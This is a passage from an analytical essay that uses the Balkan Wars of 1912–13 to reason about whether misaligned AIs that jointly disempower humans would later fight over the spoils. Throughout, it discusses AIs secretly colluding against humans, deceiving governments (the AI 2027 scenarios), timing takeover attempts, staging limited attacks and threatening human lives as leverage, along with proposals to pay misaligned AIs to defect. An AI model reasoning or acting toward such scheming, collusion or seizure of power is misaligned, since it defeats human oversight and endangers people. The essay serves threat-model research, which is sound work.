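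Goldstein also expects humans and AIs to disagree about who would win. Tests of AI systems reveal little about how well they would fight, no such war has happened before, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. The same would be true of a first war among AIs. Bulgaria had fought the Ottomans alongside its rivals for months and still badly misjudged its chances, mainly because it did not expect Romania and the Ottomans to join in. An AI could make the same mistake if its partners had a secret agreement or hidden data centres. AIs might at least interpret the same evidence similarly, though Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would.

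The way developers train AIs could make them more willing to fight. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that some kinds of training might favour spite in artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broadly human abilities or better. If a developer keeps whichever system does best relative to its opponent, a system that scores 5 against an opponent's 3 survives, and one that scores 8 against an opponent's 9 does not. Such training rewards a system for harming others even when it does worse itself as a result. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it lost nothing by going to war. But milder spite, or a taste for risk, would leave fewer settlements that both sides preferred to war.

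### Why they might settle

Some people have suggested that humans could control several misaligned AIs by playing them off against each other. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis thinks this would fail. Powerful parties that hate each other often combine against weaker ones, Ruthenis argues, because they can communicate with each other more easily than with their victims. In the essay's main illustration, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers negotiate with each other constantly but with the tribe only occasionally. They soon learn about the scheme, use it as a bargaining chip in their own talks, and make a deal at the tribe's expense.

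The founding of the League supports this argument, because governments that had been sponsoring rival bands in Macedonia a few years earlier combined against the Ottomans. But the League won its war without having agreed how to share all the land. Bulgaria and Greece had left Salonika out of their treaty, and they might not have reached one if they had insisted on settling who would get the city. AIs in a hurry to act before humans noticed them could similarly postpone the hardest question about their own division.

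The colonial example is only partly reassuring, since the European powers that had divided most of Africa were fighting each other by 1914. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay similarly called the alliance of Germany and Japan in the Second World War a coalition of necessity whose members would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. Nobody can test that claim, because they lost. The Balkan League is better evidence because it won, and its members then fought each other over the spoils.

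Ruthenis also summarises a more technical argument that AIs would cooperate. There are better and worse ways to reason, so very capable AIs would all come to reason in much the same way. Each could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, and they could in effect agree without communicating.

This might work well for two AIs in identical positions, which would probably both think of an equal split, but it is less convincing when their positions differ. In 1913 Bulgaria had a treaty right to Monastir and Serbia had an army there, and clear thinking could not show which should count for more. Goldstein discusses a related idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who found that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on a conspicuous solution, or focal point. For example, if several people must all guess the same positive number to win a prize, they tend to choose 1.

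Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would share too few focal points to keep a war between them limited, but the Balkan allies had too many when they tried to divide the land. They could obviously divide it by the treaty line, the positions of the armies, the number of troops or the balance among the states, and each ally preferred the standards that gave it more land. AIs could argue in the same way over whether to divide resources equally, by contribution to the victory, or by what each already held.

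Wei Dai, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to cooperate far more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale. They might not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, because they could merge. In *trade or merge?* (2008), an early version of the idea, Dai compares two AIs to companies that can either trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or become one firm. AIs might find merging much more attractive, since they could create a third AI to pursue both sets of goals. A merged AI would have no partner left to fight, but the original AIs would first have to settle another dispute over shares, this time over how much weight to give each one's goals.

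### Cheap coordination with three or more

Even if AI systems could coordinate easily, their agreements might not include every member of the coalition. The most productive negotiations in the spring of 1913 were between Serbia and Greece, and their purpose was to keep land from Bulgaria.

Suppose three AIs are equally strong and each holds a third of the resources. Any two can destroy the other, but the fighting would destroy 10 per cent of all the resources. The two attackers would then have 45 per cent each, so both would gain. An equal split would be safe from this kind of attack only if the fighting destroyed at least a third of the resources. The threatened AI could offer one of the attackers 60 per cent to change sides, but the other attacker could then make a better offer. Easier negotiation would speed up these offers without ending them.

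Two AIs considering an attack on a third would have one good reason to hold back, because after destroying it each would face an equally strong rival and have no possible ally. Greece had the same worry about being left alone with Bulgaria, so it allied with Serbia, the weaker of its two rivals. Greece and Serbia did not fight each other afterwards, so a pair of AIs might also reasonably expect to exclude a third without fighting each other.

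Easy coordination would clearly help the AIs avoid a fight over the division if they all made a binding agreement at the same time, before any two of them had a private understanding. The Balkan allies instead built their League from separate treaties, and Serbia's promises to Greece in 1913 were hard to reconcile with those it had made to Bulgaria in 1912.

Another suggestion is that, before moving against humans, the AIs would make sure that each of them kept some bargaining power afterwards, so that they would not have to rely on promises. Each might control certain weapons, for example, or a stage in chip production that the others needed.

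Each Balkan ally had kept this sort of bargaining power by keeping its own army. The armies gave the allies some protection, and even Bulgaria ended the second war slightly larger than it had been in 1912. But they also allowed Serbia to stay in Monastir and Bulgaria to attack. Retained power can keep a settlement in place if the shares roughly match each member's strength, that strength stays fairly constant, and everyone agrees on how strong each member is, but the allies of 1913 met none of these conditions.

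AIs might be able to keep a kind of power that protects them without threatening others, whereas an army can be used either to defend a town or to take one. For example, an AI that could instantly make its own data centres useless to an attacker would be hard to rob, but this ability would not help it rob anyone else. The Balkan states had nothing comparable, since Serbia could have made Monastir worthless to Bulgaria only by destroying the town it wanted to keep.

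### Treaties in fiction

The most detailed account of a settlement between misaligned AIs is a fictional scenario, AI 2027, by the AI Futures Project. In one of its two endings, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other against humans, although their goals differ. Each encourages its own country to arm. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two governments believe that Consensus-1 will serve their countries, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs and kills almost everyone in 2030.

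The replacement happens gradually and each side monitors the other, so neither AI has to trust the other for it to work. If one AI cheats when the change is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the new AI, Consensus-1, along with everything its opponent controls. Either could hide some data centres, but once most of the machines on both sides run Consensus-1, they will hunt for the hidden ones.

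Consensus-1 would be a far better arbitrator than the tsar, because its only aim would be the compromise and it would already control the disputed resources. The tsar would have had the same advantage in 1913 only if troops committed solely to enforcing his ruling had replaced the Serbian and Bulgarian garrisons in each town.

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 also settle their shares earlier, while humans are still formally in charge, so each still needs the other's silence. The Balkan allies put off their division until after the peace, when they no longer needed each other. If AIs could complete a division before they won, they would avoid the period in which the League broke up.

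But the plan is weakest at the start, when Consensus-1 runs only 1 per cent of the machines and can hardly deter anyone from cheating. The two AIs must also be able to give a new AI exactly the goals they have agreed on, and to check that they have succeeded. The scenario describes this as impossible today but easy for a superintelligence that has solved the problem of controlling AIs smarter than itself. The scenario shows how a settlement could work, but its writers chose the outcome, so it is not evidence that real AIs would reach one.

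The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the assumptions and ends with a different deal. A misaligned American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with Deep-1, a misaligned Chinese AI. To keep either from cheating, they mix hundreds of thousands of copies of both throughout the Chinese company's operations. It is as if the Serbs and Bulgarians had really held their conquests in common, with soldiers from both armies in every garrison.

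Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, later negotiate with Elara-3, a third AI that is loyal to the United States. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of the universe beyond Earth, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 and the humans it represents get 25 per cent. The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war, but they get three-quarters between them because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk everything.

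They again build an enforcer, but it needs special chips that take nearly a year to manufacture. In the meantime, humans have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and allow inspections, while the two misaligned AIs stay ready to resume their plans for conquest. This wait resembles the months in 1913 when the allies had not yet divided their gains and used the time to find partners and move troops. The AIs in the story still face powerful human governments and a rival AI that could beat them. As with the victors over Napoleon, a strong opponent gives them a reason to keep their agreement, which a coalition that had already disempowered humans would not have.

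In the other ending of AI 2027, the American AI answers to a committee of humans, and the Chinese AI is misaligned but weaker. The Chinese AI cooperates immediately in return for resources in deep space. This could suit both sides, since space is vast and the Chinese AI would probably lose a fight. But it receives the resources only after it has helped, when it may no longer be able to enforce the deal. Bulgaria was in a similar position in 1912. It sent its army to Thrace, which kept most of the Ottoman forces away from Serbia, and trusted Serbia to hand over Monastir after the war.

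### Would greater intelligence be enough?

Clifton's article is part of a sequence on preventing conflict between AGIs, which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) introduce in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The article asks when agents that consistently choose whatever they expect to serve their goals best would end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. Apart from a few unlikely cases, Clifton finds three causes: hidden information, the inability to make credible promises, and a failure to coordinate on any of the available settlements. The first two come from Fearon's work.

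Capable AIs might deal with hidden information much better than governments. A government that wants to prove its strength may have to reveal its plans and weaknesses. AIs could instead make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report only what the negotiators needed to know. An AI could prove that it had a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, without revealing the weapon that gave it the advantage. If AIs could disclose information on agreed conditions and make binding commitments, a peaceful settlement would always be available to them. Bulgaria would have gained a great deal from such inspection in June 1913, because it might have learned that Romania was not bluffing.

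But these abilities might arrive too late, because AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other's reasoning or design successors that reliably keep a treaty. An AI that took the time to make itself more transparent could also fall behind less scrupulous rivals. Clifton thinks these problems are most plausible in the early stages of AI development.

AIs that had already disempowered humans would presumably be past the earliest stage, so this objection is weaker for them. But they could win by hacking, persuading people or building weapons, none of which requires being able to prove one's intentions to another AI. The Balkan allies defeated an empire in a few weeks but had no reliable way to hold each other to their agreements. How likely a victorious AI coalition would be to fight may depend mostly on whether AIs became able to prove their intentions to each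 other before they became able to disempower humans.

Even agents that could make perfect commitments might commit to incompatible demands. Suppose two AIs must each choose a bargaining position before seeing the other's. Each can either demand 70 per cent of the resources and promise to fight for it, or be flexible. The table gives invented results, with the first AI's share listed first.

| | Second AI is flexible | Second AI demands 70 |
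|---|---|---|
| First AI is flexible | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| First AI demands 70 | 70, 30 | 10, 10 |

If an AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will make the demand, it can expect 46 from making the demand itself (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10) and 42 from being flexible (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30), so it makes the demand. If the other AI reasons in the same way, war is certain because both can keep their word. Each ends up with 10, although both acted sensibly on what they believed.

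Something like this happened in May 1913, when Serbia and Greece secretly promised to support each other's frontiers while Bulgaria was insisting on the treaty line. The governments could still have changed their positions, though doing so would have done them some political damage, but an AI that had built its demand into its own design might be unable to change it.

Clifton suggests that AIs could protect themselves by agreeing in advance on a procedure to use if their commitments clashed, and on a second in case they clashed over the first. The allies of 1912 had agreed to let Russia settle any dispute, but they had no second procedure to use when they disagreed about what Russia was allowed to decide. AIs could prepare more carefully if they foresaw the need. But Clifton warns that a modest improvement in the ability to make commitments could do more harm than good, because it might encourage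 AIs to make threats that they then had to carry out.

### Copies or rivals?

All these arguments assume that the victorious AIs would have different goals. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, expected between three and ten companies to be able to train the most powerful models. Each company would run a vast number of copies of its model, and if the copies got their deepest values from their shared training, they would act together like a colony of ants. Conflict would then be between different companies' models, which might make agreements resembling treaties. If companies instead trained each copy separately for its own job, there could be many more, smaller factions.

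If many agents from a single developer cooperated in an attack, they would show that AI agents can organise themselves, but they might be more like soldiers in one army than like Serbia and Bulgaria. They would have no spoils to divide if they all wanted the same result, and would become rivals only if each wanted something for itself, such as its own high score.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate although people do not want them to. A joint attack by one developer's agents would come closest to collusion, and it would not show whether AIs with different goals would peacefully share what they had won. The paper also criticises developers for testing their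 systems in isolation when those systems will soon have to deal with each other.

A more relevant experiment would give models from different developers different goals, then have them defeat an opponent together and divide the winnings. Ke, Konrad and Morath have used the basic design with human participants. With AIs, researchers could also change the partners' relative strength after the victory, or let the models inspect each other's instructions before making promises.

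Board games of alliance and betrayal are a less reliable guide. In So Long Sucker, four players need each other's help but only one can win, so the rules force somebody to break an agreement. Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe, allows the survivors to agree on a draw. But if researchers tell a model to win, its betrayal of an ally may only show that it followed instructions. Nothing required the Balkan allies to seek sole victory, and each could have avoided a second war in June 1913 and still had more land than it started with.

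## Could the defeated side gain from the victors' quarrel?

If the members of an AI coalition might fight each other after winning, humans could hope that the AIs would foresee the quarrel and never combine, or that humans would recover something once it began. The Ottomans could have hoped for the same in 1912 and 1913, but the Balkan states combined against them anyway, and the Ottomans recovered only a small part of what they had lost when the victors fought each other.

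### A quarrel that outsiders expected

Kochovski writes that the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy predicted a "bloody quarrel among the allies themselves", especially if the Ottomans lost. He does not say who made the prediction or when, and he was writing more than eighty years later, so hindsight may have sharpened his version of it. It is still plausible that they predicted this, since armed bands from the allied countries had been killing each other in Macedonia for years. He also reports that Austria-Hungary warned the Bulgarians not to count on Russian diplomacy. The warning was sound, but Austria-Hungary wanted to weaken a Russian-backed bloc, so the Bulgarians had reason to discount it.

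The allies could see the danger too. Milovanović had worried that each army would rush to occupy the disputed land, and Pašić was claiming towns beyond the treaty line before the fighting started. They formed the alliance anyway because none of them could beat the Ottomans alone, and the quarrel would come only if they won.

Rivalry with Serbia and Greece even gave Bulgaria a reason to ally with them. Gueshoff explains in *L'Alliance balkanique* that if Bulgaria had gone to war without an agreement, the Serbs and Greeks might have intervened on terms much worse for Bulgaria. Venizelos similarly joined the war because he feared that the Slavs would otherwise take Macedonia.

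The diplomat Rizov favoured working with the Albanians because, he said, Bulgaria had "nothing to divide" with them. Kochovski thinks he was right. But the partners who could help Bulgaria most wanted the same land it did, while the Albanians had no state or fleet, and most of them ended up fighting for the Ottomans.

Still, rivalry had protected the Ottomans by keeping the Balkan states apart for two decades after the first proposal for an alliance in 1891. That protection ended once Italy's attack made the Ottomans look beatable. Rivalry among AIs might likewise prevent a coalition only while it had little chance of winning.

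### Offers from Constantinople

The Ottomans also tried to win over individual states. They approached Bulgaria in 1911, before the League existed. Gueshoff wanted an understanding with the Young Turks, and that summer he discussed one with Assim Bey, the Ottoman minister in Sofia, who also criticised his own side's treatment of the Bulgarians. Assim then became foreign minister and sent Sofia his terms, which were that neither country would interfere in the other's internal affairs, each would govern without giving the other cause for complaint, and both would promise, perhaps for ten years, not to try to expand.

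Under the Ottoman proposal, Bulgaria would have given up any say in Macedonia in return for a vague promise of better government there. Gueshoff calls the proposal stillborn and says that neither Assim nor the new minister in Sofia ever mentioned it again. He wrote this to justify a war, but he had publicly committed himself to peace with the Ottomans and had little reason to turn down a serious offer. A deal with Bulgaria was probably the Ottomans' best chance to prevent the League, because the other members could hardly have fought without Bulgaria's army.

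The Ottomans made Greece a more concrete offer, but only about a year later. On 19 October 1912 the Greek foreign minister told parliament that the Ottoman government had tried "by all sorts of promises" to detach Greece from its allies, according to a cable in the Wairarapa Age's *Greece and Turkey* (1912). Three days later Reuters' correspondent in Athens reported that the Ottomans had offered to give up Crete and to link the Greek and Ottoman railways, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Offer to the Greeks* (1912). Neither cable dates the offer, though the Ottomans presumably made it before they declared war on 17 October. The foreign minister also had reason to advertise Greece's loyalty to its allies.

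By then the Ottomans had little of Crete left to give. The island already governed itself, according to Yellice's *Sorunlu Ada Girit*, a study of the dispute over Crete. In December 1911 and April 1912, French and British warships stopped Cretan deputies sailing to take seats in the Greek parliament. Venizelos, himself a Cretan, wanted to keep the deputies out because admitting them would have meant fighting the Ottomans alone. On 14 October 1912, with the alliance complete, he let them in, and the Ottomans only recalled their envoy. The Greek minister in Paris said the alliance had removed any reason to fear the Ottomans.

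Greece could therefore expect to get Crete by staying in the League, and perhaps Salonika as well. If it left, it would have to trust the Ottomans to hand over the island after they had beaten the other three allies and no longer needed Greek neutrality. Ottoman public opinion made such a handover hard to believe in. In 1910 protesters at a mass meeting in Izmir sent the government a telegram demanding "death or Crete", and Yellice writes that such protests left ministers little room to compromise. This pressure may also be why the offer came so late.

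### What the Ottomans got back

The quarrel let the Ottomans retake Adrianople because they still had an army at Chataldzha, Bulgaria was busy fighting elsewhere, and the allies fell out before Bulgaria had properly secured its new province. But the Ottomans recovered land only from Bulgaria, which was losing the new war, and not from Serbia or Greece. They permanently lost Macedonia, Kosovo, Albania and Crete. According to 1914-1918-online, as many as 125,000 Ottoman soldiers died in the two wars; its figures for the four allies total about 113,500.

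The people of Macedonia were in a worse position than the Ottoman government. In March 1912 the Bulgarian consul general in Salonika reported that Macedonian Bulgarians wanted Ottoman rule to end, whoever came next, because nothing could be worse. Many of them then came under Serbian and Greek officials, and the Carnegie commission described how these officials treated Bulgarian schools and priests. 1914-1918-online puts civilian deaths from disease and other causes in the tens of thousands and records deliberate atrocities in every theatre of war.

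The villagers had no army, so none of the victors had to offer them much for their support. The 1912 treaty had named an autonomous Macedonia as the first option, but the Treaty of Bucharest divided the region. Humans who had lost the ability to resist would be more like these villagers than like the Ottoman government, which could wait for an opening and send in troops.

### Would rivalry make AIs attack too early?

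Rivalry might help humans sooner, by pushing some AIs to attack too early and fail. An AI that wanted control would usually gain by waiting while it collected money, knowledge and influence. But developers would keep releasing AIs with different goals, possibly including its own next version, since retraining could change what the system wanted. The AI would have to weigh its growing chance of defeating humans against the growing number of rivals it would face afterwards.

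Suppose an AI has a 1 per cent chance of defeating humans today, and that it and one equal rival would then fight for control. Its overall chance of ending up in control is 0.5 per cent. Suppose also that in three years its chance against humans will be 8 per cent. If there are four equally strong AIs by then, its overall chance will be 2 per cent, so it should wait. If there are 32, its overall chance will be only 0.25 per cent, so it has a better chance if it attacks now, even though it will almost certainly fail.

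On this reasoning, AIs that improved slowly would try to take over first, and their failures would warn humans about the other AIs. AIs might also inform on each other to win human trust, or help humans stop whichever AI was closest to taking over.

The argument works only if just one AI can win in the end. If AIs could share control, a new AI would be a possible partner as well as a rival. A group that pooled its knowledge might improve its chances against humans faster than new competitors appeared, then wait until it was nearly certain to win. It could also eliminate AIs that refused to join. And if one AI became overwhelmingly powerful within months, rivals would have little time to emerge.

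An AI might also arrange for a competitor to carry out an early, limited attack that killed some people, hoping that frightened governments would slow the development of new AIs.

Venizelos went to war sooner than he had expected because of rivalry, but he attacked alongside three other states, and they won. Defeating an attack doesn't necessarily save the defenders either. The Ottomans crushed the Macedonian rising of 1903 but lost the region nine years later.

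### Paying an AI to change sides

An AI with a poor chance of taking over might prefer a deal with humans. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an essay that deliberately argues one side to provoke disagreement, proposes that humans promise a large reward to any misaligned AI that helps them, or at least refrains from helping other AIs take over. Humans would give the reward once they were safe and could check what the AI had done. Developers would also try to give successive generations of AIs different initial goals, so that a misaligned AI could not count on a later one to share its goals.

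The essay gives a formula for when an AI would accept. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose an AI values a takeover by other AIs at 100 and the human reward at 20, and gets nothing if humans win without its help. Humans have a 75 per cent chance of winning if it helps them and a 70 per cent chance if it works against them. Helping is worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 to the AI, and working against them is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. The AI helps, although it would much rather see the other AIs win, because its choice changes the humans' chance of winning by only five percentage points.

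If the AI doubts that humans will pay, it has less reason to help them, but in this example it still helps if it thinks the chance of payment is better than one in three. If other AIs promise it an extra 40 for its support, working against humans would be worth 0.3 × 140 = 42, and the AI changes sides if it is at least 83 per cent sure that they would keep their word.

Humans would have the same difficulty as the Ottomans had with Greece, because they would owe the AI payment only after they had won and no longer needed its help. The essay argues that the reward would cost a much richer future civilisation very little and that breaking the promise would be wrong. Many of the people who made the promise might also still be alive. The essay suggests written commitments, statements by AI companies and a fund set aside in advance, but acknowledges that these would still leave an AI far from certain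 that it would be paid.

It also recommends building trust by giving some rewards immediately. An AI that admitted to being misaligned might get computing time in a secure environment, or a donation to a cause it cared about. Developers couldn't get the same result by rewarding confessions in training, because that would teach AIs to call themselves misaligned whether they were or not.

Whether an AI trusted humans more than other AIs would probably depend on how capable it was. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* argues that an AI of roughly human ability, which could not take over even with the other AIs of its day, would find it easier to trust humans it could talk to than future AIs it knew nothing about. Humans can also use courts and contracts, while AIs secretly planning to seize power show by doing so that they lie and break rules. The essay accepts,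 however, that AIs well above human level might prefer each other, because they might communicate secretly, understand each other's reasoning, and perhaps rewrite their own code to bind themselves.

The size of the reward also matters. An AI that would be satisfied with a modest amount might accept a promise from a single company. One that always wanted more might hold out for a large share of all future resources, which humans may be unwilling to offer. Even if they were willing, they would probably need a government to make the promise hard to reverse. The AI's usefulness also limits what humans could sensibly offer, since one that raised their chance of winning by only one percentage point would not be worth more than 1 per cent of the future to them.

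Such offers could help and would require fairly little, but the essay's guess is that they matter 100 to 1,000 times less than making AIs share human goals. The Ottoman experience suggests making such offers early. Assim's terms reached Bulgaria before it had a treaty with Serbia, and a real concession on Macedonia might then have been enough. By the time the Ottomans offered Crete, Greece had allies and could take the island without Ottoman permission.

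### What humans would need to keep

Humans could benefit from a later split among victorious AIs only if they still had something comparable to the army at Chataldzha, which the Ottomans kept only because the League had failed to destroy it. The most plausible candidate is control over electricity, computer networks or chip production, because every AI would depend on them, though today's human population probably could not live without electricity either. But if humans could still cut off the AIs' electricity, they would not be fully disempowered, and a coalition would have good reason to take that ability away before dividing the spoils.

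The split would also have to come early, while the AIs still needed people to run power stations and factories. An AI that expected to lose to its partners might then protect humans or even arm them. Bulgaria made a comparable choice when it allied with the Ottomans in 1914, but the Ottomans had soldiers to offer. Humans could add less to any AI's strength as AIs became more capable than them.

People without such leverage would more likely suffer from a war among AIs than gain from it. The AIs would have reason to attack each other's power supplies, factories and networks. People would depend on many of the same systems for water, food and medicine, so many people could die even if no AI wanted to harm them.

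The Balkan armies had some reason to spare Macedonia's villagers, since each government wanted to count as many of them as possible among its own nation, but soldiers still burned many villages. AIs might have no use for people. If one AI did want to keep humans alive, its rivals could threaten to kill people unless that AI gave up resources.
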